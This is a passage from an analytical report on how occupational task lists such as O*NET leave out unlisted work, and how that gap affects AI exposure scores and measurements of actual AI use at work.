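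For about a quarter of occupations, where workers are scarce or hard to reach, O*NET instead asks supervisors, trainers and experienced workers, whom it treats as occupational experts and usually finds through professional associations. Because fewer employers and employees now respond, O*NET expects to use experts for up to 40 per cent of occupations by February 2027. That may make unlisted work harder to find, because a trainer probably knows best how people should do a job but may not know what they do when the proper procedure fails.

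For each task on the inventory, respondents say whether it is part of their job, and those who do it rate how important it is, from 1 to 5, and how often they do it. A task is core if at least 67 per cent of respondents do it and its average importance is at least 3. Otherwise it is supplemental. If 60 of 100 agents handle calls in Spanish, that task is supplemental even if all 60 give it the top rating. A task that 95 agents do but rate below 3 on average is also supplemental. Supplemental tasks stay on the list, though some exposure scores give them half the weight of core tasks.

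The relevance test can also exclude work that every agent does, if the details differ between companies. Suppose 20 companies of equal size each have an awkward billing system of their own, and every agent spends five hours a week, an eighth of their working time, working around it. Each workaround is part of the job for only 5 per cent of agents, so it would fall far below the 67 per cent line even if a writer had drafted a statement for it. A broader statement, such as "deal with problems in company systems", would apply to all of them but would hardly describe what any of them does.

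### Tasks that workers write in

Workers can write in tasks that they think the list is missing. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Occupational Task Statements from the O*NET*, Van Iddekinge, Tsacoumis and Donsbach (2002) analysed early write-ins and reviewed the existing tasks of a sample of occupations. All three worked at HumRRO, a research organisation that does much of O*NET's technical work. They recommended a way to decide which listed tasks are critical to an occupation and a standard process for analysing write-ins.

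A task that a worker writes in can show that the list has a gap, but not how large the gap is, because the task may take ten minutes a month or ten hours a week. People also tend to leave out whatever they do not think of as work. An agent who calms callers all day might well write in "process warranty claims" and never mention the calming.

### Work activities and working conditions

Work that is too general for a task statement may still appear elsewhere in O*NET, which has separate files on work activities and work context, its name for working conditions. The work activities file rates 41 generalised activities for every occupation, including "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others", which fairly describes calming an angry caller. The figure for agents who face angry people every day comes from the work context file.

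O*NET covers some of the human side of a job, but these files don't help much in working out how many hours a machine could take over. Workers rate how important an activity is and how much skill it requires, and neither rating can be turned into a share of the week. The activities also overlap with the tasks. An agent who refunds a customer is doing a listed task and may also be resolving a conflict.

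O*NET's more specific categories, the intermediate and detailed work activities, don't help find omitted work either. O*NET builds them by linking and grouping the task statements, so a piece of work with no task statement has no detailed activity.

Researchers can still use the other files to judge the listed tasks more carefully. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) attaches six descriptions of an occupation's working conditions to each of its tasks, including how often workers talk face to face, how exact they have to be, and how responsible they are for other people's safety. It does this because a task may look suitable for AI on paper even though doing it properly requires someone to be in the room. The correction is crude because all the tasks in an occupation get the same six values, so a nurse's paperwork gets the same rating for face-to-face contact as bedside care.

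Some work isn't recorded in any of these files. O*NET has a rating for how much agents communicate with colleagues, but none for knowing about the billing system's double charges. In *The O-NET content model* (2016), the sociologist Michael Handel called the database's scope and sampling impressive, but found significant gaps and duplication even in its general categories, and wording that was often vague or too complicated.

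Much of what the task lists omit is what industrial psychologists call contextual performance, as distinct from task performance. HumRRO's examples are collaboration and helping others. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the O*NET programme, covers 19 prominent studies of AI and work, 16 of which used O*NET data. Most looked only at tasks. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance far less than task performance, and infer that the studies may have overstated how much of a job AI can automate or improve.

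This is close to the second reading of the claim about visible work, that machines take over only what is listed, and it comes from people who help to run the list, including Lewis, who works at the National Center for O*NET Development. But the review offers no measurements to support this expectation. Explaining a spreadsheet to a confused colleague is contextual performance, and the colleague can now ask a chatbot instead. Other kinds, such as staying late to cover for somebody who is ill, look much safer. The review proposes 16 new measures of AI's effect on work, four of them for contextual performance, and its writers currently plan to have several language models do the rating.

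### How the lists gain new tasks

Trained analysts check task suggestions from workers and experts against set criteria and write a task statement for each suggestion that meets the criteria (Dahlke and Putka, 2021, *Streamlining the Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*). O*NET publishes the statement as an "emerging task" and includes it in later surveys, where people rate it like any other task.

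The name is a little misleading, because many of these tasks are not new. In August 2025 O*NET added ["Conduct blood typing and antibody screening"] for laboratory technologists, though laboratories have typed blood since the early twentieth century. Nine motorcycle mechanics had written in to say that they diagnose electrical problems, and a 2024 entry for facilities managers covers approving their employees' pay. The older lists may have covered some of this work in broader terms, but ordinary parts of a job can evidently go years without a task statement of their own.

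In February 2025 O*NET published a revised procedure. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*, describe its use of natural language processing (software that analyses text) to automate some of the review. Dahlke and Putka began this automation in 2021, and the revision streamlines the work further and increases its output. Each suggestion must still be turned into a statement about one occupation, and nobody rates it until a later survey. The change should help with common tasks that had not yet been added, but it does much less for work that differs from one firm to the next.

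O*NET has also widened its sources for emerging tasks. Its older documentation describes these tasks as coming from workers' suggestions, but *Emerging Tasks* now also draws on research into new technologies and information from professional associations. Since release 29.0, in 2024, the file has not shown how many people suggested each task. Earlier releases showed that nine mechanics had proposed the electrical work and that only four experts had proposed a task for industrial ecologists.

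O*NET has far fewer emerging tasks than tasks on its main lists. There were 388 emerging tasks in release 23.1, 240 in release 26.1 and 338 in release 31.0, and some of these only reword existing tasks. The total is a poor measure of how much is missing because it can fall when O*NET moves emerging tasks onto the main lists. The main lists grew only slightly, from 18,796 statements in release 29.0 to 18,838 in release 31.0.

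Updates also take time. In release 31.0, O*NET updated the task ratings of 205 occupations and the emerging tasks of 49. At that pace, it would take about four and a half years to cover all 923. Some proposed tasks stay pending much longer. In July 2011, O*NET recorded employee safety training as an emerging task for managers of geothermal power plants, and it was still listed as a proposal in a version of the emerging tasks file with entries from August 2024.

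### Shares that add up to one

Since O*NET does not ask how long tasks take, researchers who want to know where the working week goes have to estimate it. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, do this for 12,495 tasks. Both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They start from the answers about frequency and turn each one into a number of occasions per year, so that "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. People who don't do the task count as zero. If half the workers in an occupation do something daily and the other half never do it, the average is 130. A task's share is then

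share = yearly occasions of the task ÷ yearly occasions of all listed tasks in the occupation

This equals a share of time only if every task in the occupation takes equally long. Suppose a worker answers a two-minute query every hour and writes one three-hour report a day. The formula gives the queries 89 per cent and the report 11 per cent, but the report takes 92 per cent of the time spent on the two. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to long, rare tasks, and they test it with other assumptions about duration. They argue that frequency should account for most of the variation because it differs so widely between tasks, by a factor of up to about two thousand.

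They find that work is fairly concentrated. In the median occupation people do 19 tasks, and on average the top three account for about 31 per cent of the estimated labour input, compared with 16 per cent if all tasks had equal shares. These shares are useful for weighting exposure scores, because an unweighted count gives a task that people do once a year as much weight as one that fills their mornings.

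But the method cannot detect unlisted work. The shares add up to one because Bouquet and Sheffi divide by the total for the listed tasks, and they would still add up to one if the list covered only half of what people did. If u is the fraction of working time that goes on unlisted work, and the listed shares are otherwise right, then

true share of the week = (1 − u) × share of listed work

In the ten-worker example, u was 120 out of 400, or 0.3, so the top three tasks would take about 22 per cent of the week instead of 31. The share of every other listed task would shrink in the same proportion. The formula is easy to apply once u is known, but u can't be calculated from O*NET's answers.

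The total number of occasions does not show how much of the working day the listed tasks fill either. If people do three tasks "hourly or more", the formula gives 6,240 occasions, three times the number of hours in a standard working year. This is possible because each occasion may take five minutes. A long list of frequent tasks can therefore look like more than a full job while leaving half the day unaccounted for.

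If O*NET asked people how long each task takes as well as how often they do it, researchers could add up the hours and compare the total with the hours worked. The difference would be a very rough estimate of unlisted work, because people do several things at once and are bad at judging how long things take, but researchers could use it instead of assuming there is no unlisted work.

### The case for the lists

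Much of this criticism blames O*NET for failing at something it was not designed to do. The Department of Labor describes O*NET's users as people choosing careers, job centres deciding which training to pay for, colleges, and employers who are hiring. Someone deciding whether to become a customer service agent needs to know that the job involves taking orders and facing angry people, but it matters little to them that O*NET lists the first under tasks and the second under working conditions.

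Another central aim of O*NET was to make occupations comparable. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose analysts watched and interviewed workers and then wrote a separate description for each occupation. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), critics objected that the dictionary had no common language for comparing jobs. Ratings that apply to every occupation solve that problem, partly by leaving out local detail.

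The same review found no close substitute for O*NET as a source on what Americans do at work. Two smaller surveys, one of them by Handel, collected task data from individual workers, so they can show how people in the same occupation differ, which O*NET's averages conceal. The National Research Council noted that O*NET uses probability sampling to select respondents for about 75 per cent of occupations, which makes it much more likely to represent the workforce than a handful of interviews would be.

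Workers can also add tasks to the lists. This safeguard works best for tasks that many people do and can easily name, as the blood typing example shows, and worst for those that are specific to one employer or too habitual to mention.

Job adverts are the main alternative for researchers who want more current data. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, have published software that finds O*NET's categories in a large collection of adverts. Putka and colleagues warn that employers write adverts partly as marketing and follow no common standard, but acknowledge that adverts are more current and show differences between jobs in the same occupation. An advert may name the billing software that a call centre uses, which O*NET's list can't do, but it is unlikely to mention the software's faults, such as charging people twice.

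## Exposure scores and the error caused by unlisted work

Researchers turn a task list into an exposure score by asking the same question about every task and averaging the answers. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, would let an average worker finish a task in half the time or less without lowering its quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

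### From ratings to a score

Raters gave each task one of three labels. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, exposed with software if that would require a program built on top of the model, and otherwise not exposed. Repairing faulty products is not exposed under these rules, because it requires manual work. Negotiating a contract is exposed with software, on the reasoning that both sides could explain their positions to a model and let it resolve their disputes, if enough people agreed to use such a tool.

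Raters never had to decide whether calming an angry caller was exposed, because O*NET does not list the task. The instructions could have supported either rating. Raters were supposed to mark work that needs a lot of human contact, such as a demonstration in person, as not exposed, but the examples of useful software included a tool that suggests replies to customer service agents during a conversation.

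The research team and annotators who had previously reviewed model output for OpenAI rated O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities and some of its tasks. An early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. On the paper's main measure, the human and GPT-4 ratings agreed about two-thirds of the time. Most of the annotators did not know which occupation an activity belonged to, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators came from a narrow range of jobs.

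To score an occupation, the researchers gave each directly exposed task one point, each task exposed with software half a point, and every other task zero. They then averaged the points, usually counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. Suppose that 4 of the customer service agent's 13 tasks are directly exposed, 5 are exposed with software and 4 are not exposed. If all 13 count equally, the occupation scores 6.5 out of 13, or 50 per cent. The score would be 31 per cent with no credit for software that nobody has built yet, and 69 per cent with full credit.

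With half credit, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. These shares of tasks don't account for how long each task takes. Barbers were rated as fairly exposed, presumably because bookkeeping counts as much as cutting hair.

They also warned that it was unclear whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, and whether doing so systematically leaves out things that are "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". They said their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown did not represent how people do most of their work. They did not estimate how much such omissions might matter.

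### How large the error can be

The error can be written as a short formula. Let u be the share of working hours that goes on unlisted work, e_L the exposed share of listed hours, and e_U the exposed share of unlisted hours. Exposure across the whole job is then

true exposure = (1 − u) × e_L + u × e_U

A score covers only the listed hours, so even if its ratings are perfect, it overstates exposure by

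e_L − true exposure = u × (e_L − e_U)

An occupation's exposure score is too high if its unlisted work is less exposed than its listed work, and too low if the unlisted work is more exposed. If the two are equally exposed, the score is right, however much the list leaves out.

In the earlier example of ten workers, u is 0.3. If half of their listed hours are exposed and none of the unlisted ones, true exposure is 35 per cent, as before. If all 120 unlisted hours are exposed too, it is 260 hours out of 400, or 65 per cent. The room for error in each direction depends on the score:

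| Score from the list | True exposure if no unlisted work is exposed | True exposure if all of it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 37% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 90% | 63% | 93% |

Critics who say that unlisted work makes the scores too high therefore have a stronger case for highly exposed occupations, where scores can be much too high but only slightly too low. The reverse is true of manual jobs. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. Unlisted work can make a score of zero too low but not too high, as when a motorcycle mechanic spends an hour a day looking up wiring faults and writing estimates for customers, and the task list mentions neither.

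Exposure also differs from the hours that machines take over. If AI exactly halves the time for every exposed task, true exposure of 35 to 65 per cent frees 17.5 to 32.5 per cent of the week. At unchanged output, the firm with ten workers would need 1.75 to 3.25 fewer workers. Under the rubric, a task is exposed if AI saves at least half the time, so the real figures could be higher, but the rating does not measure by how much.

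If every occupation had the same share of unlisted work, and that work were equally exposed everywhere, the scores would be wrong but would still rank occupations correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the lists omit more of the work in some occupations than in others. Suppose one occupation scores 60 per cent and another 50, and none of the unlisted work in either is exposed. If unlisted work takes up 40 per cent of the week in the first occupation and 10 per cent in the second, their true exposures are 36 and 45 per cent.

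The formula also treats listed and unlisted work as separate, but raters may not keep them apart. Someone rating "refund money" may imagine a furious customer and mark the task as harder than its wording suggests. The score then already accounts for part of the unlisted work, though nobody can tell how much.

### A test on British workers

Very few studies have tried to find out how exposed the omitted work is. The closest is *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), which used a British survey instead of O*NET. In 2023–24, nearly 5,800 workers rated the importance of up to 44 activities in their jobs. The list includes handling other people's feelings, which is missing from O*NET's tasks for customer service agents. Nine language models then rated how much AI could speed up each activity in each of 25 occupational groups.

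The researchers estimated how much of the week the 44 activities covered by looking at how people's working hours rose with the number and importance of the activities they reported. The estimate was about a third of working hours, ranging from 17 per cent for machine operatives to 46 per cent for sales and customer service staff. If that is right, u is about two-thirds, and a score of 50 per cent could mean true exposure of anything from 16 to 84 per cent.

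They then tested how well different versions of the score identified people who reported using AI at work. The original score ranked a randomly chosen AI user above a randomly chosen non-user about 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when they assumed that AI could help with none of the unlisted hours, and to 52 per cent, barely better than chance, when they assumed it could help with all of them. They conclude that the unlisted time is probably a mixture of more and less exposed work, much like the listed activities.

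This is useful evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, in which the omitted hours are all safe, but weaker evidence that the error is close to zero. The assumption of full exposure was bound to do badly, because it adds the most exposure to jobs like operating machinery, where the survey covers the fewest hours. An assumption that unlisted work was, say, two-thirds as exposed as the rest might well have passed the same test. The estimate of a third is also indirect, since nobody timed the activities, and it applies to a short list of general activities that the survey's designers never meant to be complete. O*NET's lists are specific to each occupation and probably cover more.

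### Forty-seven per cent and nine per cent

Estimates of how many jobs could be automated varied widely even before researchers began rating exposure to chatbots. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, defined as a probability above 70 per cent. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on O*NET's ratings of traits such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Everyone in an occupation received the same probability.

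In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but related them to the tasks that individual workers reported in an international survey of adult skills. Under this method, two bookkeepers could face different risks if one also trained colleagues or dealt with clients.

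The fall from 47 to 9 per cent shows that workers with the same job title do different things, which an average for the occupation conceals. It does not prove that the hidden parts of jobs protect them, though people often cite it as proof. The size of the fall also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Suppose 100 bookkeepers are all given a 75 per cent probability of automation, so all of them count as high-risk. If individual estimates instead put 40 of them at 87 per cent and 60 at 67 per cent, the average is still 75 per cent, but only 40 count as high-risk.

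The gap is weak evidence about unlisted work. The survey also asked everyone about a fixed set of tasks, so it missed any its designers left out, such as handling the quirks of one firm's billing system. It did record some work that O*NET omits from particular occupations, such as the bookkeeper's training of colleagues, but comparing the two totals does not show how much of the gap came from that work. Since the probabilities derive from the same judgements about 70 occupations, the lower figure is not an independent check on what machines can do.

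### When models do the rating

Since 2023 researchers have mostly used language models to rate tasks, because a model can rate 19,000 of them cheaply. The results depend heavily on the model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models rate identical tasks using the rubric from Eloundou and colleagues. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement on the ratings fell as low as 57 per cent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14 to 51 per cent and reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

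That is a difference of 37 percentage points with the task list held fixed. In the example with 30 per cent unlisted work, changing the exposure of that work from none to complete moved the result by 30 percentage points. The rater is therefore at least as much of a concern as the list for the accuracy of a particular score.

The disagreement between models may be connected to unlisted work. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in Yin's study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues, who work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, see this as early support for the view that scores are least reliable where work depends on judgement, relationships and tacit knowledge. This is a reasonable reading, because a short statement about supervising staff leaves a rater to guess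 what the supervising involves, and drawing up rotas is much easier to automate than settling quarrels. But jobs that mix mental and physical work probably also have more tasks close to the line between two labels, where a slightly stricter rater gives a different answer. The same pattern could appear even if the task lists were complete.

Henseke and colleagues found that models disagree much less about the order of jobs than about the level of exposure. Between any two of their nine models, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs that scored above one half ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. Counts of "highly exposed" jobs are so unstable because many jobs lie near the cut-off, as they did in the bookkeeping example. Choices other than the model can have effects of similar size:

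| What changed | What the researchers counted | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for software not yet built (Eloundou and colleagues) | US workers with over half their tasks exposed | 3% | 49% |
| Model, with the 2023 rubric (Northwestern University) | Occupations at high risk | 3% | 51% |
| Model, with a revised rubric (Henseke and colleagues) | British jobs scoring above one half | under 0.1% | 38% |
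| Time saving required, half or a quarter (Henseke and colleagues) | British jobs scoring above one half | 4% | 29% |

According to Northwestern's account, the rankings in Yin's study barely correlated, which seems to contradict the British result. The rubrics probably explain much of the difference. The 2023 rubric requires a single label for each task, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label. When they gave one of their nine models the 2023 rubric, its new ranking matched its earlier one less closely than the rankings of any two of the nine models matched each other. Broad activities are also easier to rank than thousands of specific tasks.

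Averaging over many models reduces this kind of disagreement but cannot remove an error they all share. Every model was trained on public writing about AI and work, which includes firm opinions about what skills are uniquely human. If that writing underrates how well software can talk to upset customers, all nine models may too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses the technology to measure its own reach.

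Yin would nevertheless keep the scores. In her opinion piece *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), she argues that researchers should publish the range of plausible estimates and that governments should not plan training around a single number from one model.

### Attempts to build better scores

One response is to combine scores, since they measure different things. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2025), whose results Lund and colleagues summarise, found that scores from a decade of studies correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with each other. No single score predicted the risk of unemployment well. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8 per cent of the variation in that risk between occupations, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained.

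Combining scores helps cancel out the peculiarities of each method, but it doesn't recover the missing work. The combined scores describe occupations with O*NET data, though some use ratings of abilities instead of tasks. An activity that O*NET doesn't record is also missing from an average of five scores. The weights also come from fitting the scores to unemployment, which doesn't measure whether a machine can do the work.

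Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tries to measure something closer to what the critics have in mind. A model rates about 19,000 O*NET tasks on how much tacit knowledge they take, how much people vary in their ability to do them, how much training data exists, and how far the human brain has an inborn advantage over neural networks. Schaal based the ratings on the nature of the task rather than on what current systems can do, so that the index would not go out of date with each new model.

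Tacit knowledge differs from the other three traits in Schaal's results in that it rises with wages and is negatively correlated with the rest. Even so, management, science and engineering were the most exposed fields, while maintenance, farming and construction were the least. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, despite using a completely different set of questions. So rating tacit knowledge explicitly does not change the usual finding that desk jobs are the most exposed.

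Schaal's index still covers only listed tasks. It can rate a nurse's assessment of a patient as highly tacit, but it has no rating for unlisted work such as remembering which doctor ignores messages after four o'clock, which isn't tacit. The ratings also come from a model that reads one sentence about each task, which is an odd way to measure what people cannot put into words.

Desk jobs may get the highest exposure scores simply because the scores largely measure how much cognitive work a job involves. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three scores across 773 occupations. The GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.70 with an index of how much cognitive ability a job takes, and another popular score had a correlation of 0.85. Rai concludes that both largely relabel cognitive work as AI exposure. That conclusion is a little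 harsh, because language models mostly do cognitive work and an accurate score would have to reflect that. But the correlations suggest that adding a few missing tasks to each occupation's list would not change the ranking much, since the tasks added to an office job are mostly office work too.

The most thorough recent attempt is *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 tasks, and the researchers keep every answer so that others can repeat or update the exercise. For each task, a model receives relevant news and research passages along with the six ratings of working conditions. It must divide the task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that takes up most of the time, so a quick step that AI can do cannot make a slow task look exposed.

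This procedure captures some of the work that a short task statement leaves out, such as the phone calls needed to "schedule deliveries". But these details are the model's guesses, and the procedure still misses work that has no task statement. The extra context mainly changed the estimated level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The researchers also offer a version adjusted to match records of how people use Claude, and this version tends to give higher scores to well-paid occupations.

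Most of the difference between the new index and the 2023 scores came from how much weight to give tasks that would need software nobody has built. With the usual weight of one half, the adjusted version counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, and with a weight of zero it counts more. The researchers say no data can settle the right weight. Henseke and colleagues tried to infer it from reported AI use. For most of their models the best weight was below one half, often around a third, but the estimates were imprecise and one model implied a weight of about 2. The choice made almost no difference to how well the score predicted who used AI.

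Models can also agree more closely when they are asked a different question. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) bases its score on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a measure of success. It first screens out tasks that are physically infeasible for AI. Three models rated nearly 18,000 tasks this way, and their averages across occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, far closer than in Yin's study. This agreement makes the score more reliable but not more complete, because all three models rated the same list of tasks.

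### What the scores were meant to show

Defenders of the scores reply that much of the criticism wrongly treats them as forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they declined to predict how fast anyone would adopt the technology. They also said that a high score does not necessarily mean that AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* likewise calls exposure a signal of where a technology could plausibly apply, and distinguishes it from adoption, displacement and wage forecasts.

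The defence is fair to the researchers, because their definition counts an accountant as exposed when tax research takes half as long, even if the firm responds by taking on more clients and hiring a second accountant. Testing whether high scores go together with job losses requires employment records. People who quote 19 per cent as the share of jobs that AI will destroy have misread the paper.

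The defense that exposure scores only show where a technology could apply does less to answer the complaint about unlisted work. Such scores still estimate a share of the job, and the formula for the error is the same whether AI helps the worker or takes over. Some readers of the scores also need more than a rough signal. International bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund use exposure measures to describe which workers AI may affect, and Lund and colleagues complain that the original warnings do not always accompany the numbers.

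The 2023 scores are also out of date. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts unless the user supplied them. The rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* assumes a system that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software. Some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do, and some unlisted work, such as finding the right file or chasing a colleague by email, has probably become exposed as well. An old score can therefore be too low even if the occupation's task list has not changed.

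*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the American think tank Equitable Growth, says it is impossible to know whether current estimates are right, because nobody can yet compare the predictions with evidence. That is too pessimistic about how the scores rank occupations, since the British scores did better than chance at picking out people who use AI, but it is about right for the level of the scores. To correct a score for unlisted work, researchers would need to know how many hours that work takes and how much of it AI could speed up, and they have measured neither for American occupations.

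## Records and surveys of actual AI use

Researchers can also study what people already use AI for, either by sorting chatbot conversations or by surveying workers. Both methods rely on O*NET, because researchers match the conversations to its tasks and choose survey questions from its activities. Work that O*NET doesn't list is therefore hard to find in either kind of data, though some does appear.

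### From a conversation to a task

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the most detailed published account of how to sort AI conversations by occupational task. The researchers took a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from free or paid personal Claude accounts. A Claude model first judged whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task. The list of nearly 20,000 O*NET tasks was too long for one prompt, so the researchers arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the tasks at the bottom. Claude worked down the tree, choosing the best fit at each level until it reached a single task.

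People checked 150 of these matches and judged 95 per cent acceptable at the top level and 86 per cent at the bottom. That is good for a choice among so many tasks, but "acceptable" is a lenient standard. A checker could well accept "edit written materials" as the label for a conversation about rewording an apology to a customer, whoever the user was. The first question was also lenient, since about 23 per cent of the conversations that passed it had nothing to do with anyone's job. For example, a person planning their own meals counted towards the work of dietitians.

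### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned these matches into a measure called observed exposure. They used data from August and November 2025, which covered work-related conversations with Claude and traffic from software that businesses had connected to it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* sets out the formula, which for each task amounts to

task score = 0, if the task has fewer than 100 work-related observations or the 2023 ratings marked it as not exposed

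task score = between 0.5 and 1, otherwise

The minimum of 100 observations is about 0.0025 per cent of the traffic, which implies roughly four million observations. A task scores 0.5 if Claude only assists people with it and 1 if Claude does it with little human involvement. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

Suppose customer service agents spend 30 per cent of their listed time answering routine questions, which firms have fully automated, and 20 per cent writing up records with Claude's help. They spend 10 per cent on a task with 60 observations and the rest on tasks with none. The occupation scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The task with 60 observations adds nothing until it reaches 100 observations, when it adds at least five points.

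On this measure, computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Claude covers 33 per cent of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, while the 2023 ratings implied 94 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero. Only 7.6 per cent of the tasks compared in *Who Counts as Exposed?* score above zero. A task may score zero because nobody uses AI for it, because people use another company's product, or because they use AI for it too rarely to reach the minimum.

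Giving automated use twice the weight of assistance makes sense for finding jobs at risk, though the factor of two is a judgement. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge such judgements at every step. They found that other reasonable choices hardly changed the ranking of jobs, but all of those versions used the same task list.

The condition about the 2023 ratings matters more for the claim about visible work. Around 3 per cent of Claude use falls on tasks that those ratings marked as not exposed, and observed exposure counts all of it as zero. The measure therefore cannot detect AI use on tasks the raters had ruled out, though it can show where people have not yet used AI for tasks the raters thought possible.

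### Where unlisted work ends up

Suppose an agent asks Claude to write a note warning colleagues that the billing system is charging customers twice, and no task on the agent's list covers this. The conversation involves work, so it passes the first question, and Claude then looks for the closest task in the tree. If it chooses one about keeping records of customer contacts, the note counts as AI use on the agent's listed work. If it chooses one about drafting notices, which O*NET lists only for office clerks, the note counts toward the clerks' occupation instead. In either case, the note is left out of the results if few other conversations match the chosen task.

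Whichever of these happens, the way conversations are sorted keeps unlisted work out of the published figures, so the figures are not evidence that people use Claude only for listed tasks. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET cannot contain every task in the economy, and give this as one reason some conversations will always be hard to classify.

### Asking workers

Surveys can link AI use to a worker's occupation, which the text of a conversation often does not reveal. The most detailed American survey, reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The respondents were adults under 65 from a commercial online panel, weighted to match official labour statistics. Each typed in a job title and said whether they used generative AI for their job. They then saw the ten most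 important activities for their occupation, according to O*NET's ratings, and ticked those they did. AI users also ticked the ones that AI regularly helped with.

By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used AI for their jobs, which Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow" adoption. At least a fifth of workers used it in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but fewer than half did in about 60 per cent of occupations. Majority use was rarer for individual activities. Fewer than 3 per cent of activities had a majority of workers using AI for them, and none had more than 70 per cent. Rates by occupation ranged from 87 per cent for computer and information research scientists to 5 per cent for animal caretakers.

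The best of the six exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tried explained 53 per cent of the variation in AI use between occupations, and the best task-level score explained 44 per cent of the variation between activities. The 2023 scores explained 50 per cent of the variation between occupations when tasks that needed software nobody had yet built counted fully, and 5 per cent when those tasks counted for nothing. The British survey had mostly pointed to a weight below one half for such tasks.

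The scores were much worse at predicting what a particular person would do. The activity a worker was doing explained about 11 per cent of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding consistent differences between individuals raised that to 44 per cent. Some people use AI for most of what they do while colleagues doing the same work hardly use it, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. This is a problem for any theory in which the nature of a task, including whether anybody has written it down, determines whether a machine does it.

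Some occupations' rates of AI use were far from those predicted. The rate among receptionists was 8 per cent against a predicted 54, perhaps because of fixed procedures and confidential records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers it was 49 per cent against a predicted 21. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short account by the same researchers, notes that manual jobs like these also involve finding information, planning and communicating. A task list for laundry work probably includes little of this, so the workers may be using AI for unlisted tasks. But the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so a single surprising figure may be due to chance.

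Task lists also include many activities that particular workers don't do. Survey respondents ticked, on average, only 4.7 of the ten activities that were supposed to be the most important in their occupation. An exposure score based on all the listed activities can also be wrong about a worker for this reason, even if the list is complete.

Respondents could not add activities of their own, so the detailed questions miss unlisted work. The opening question covers it, because anyone who uses AI for any part of the job can answer yes. Counting the people who use AI at work but not for any of the ten activities would therefore be a simple test for unlisted uses. Some of them would be using it for listed tasks outside the top ten, but a large number would be hard to explain without unlisted work.

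### Why the logs and the survey disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their results with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, after sorting all four sources into the same 332 O*NET activities. No two of the four had a correlation above 0.4. In each company's logs, a single broad activity took a large share of use:

| Activity | Where it was the largest | Share of use there | Share of AI use in the survey | Workers whose occupation lists it |
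|---|---|---|---|---|
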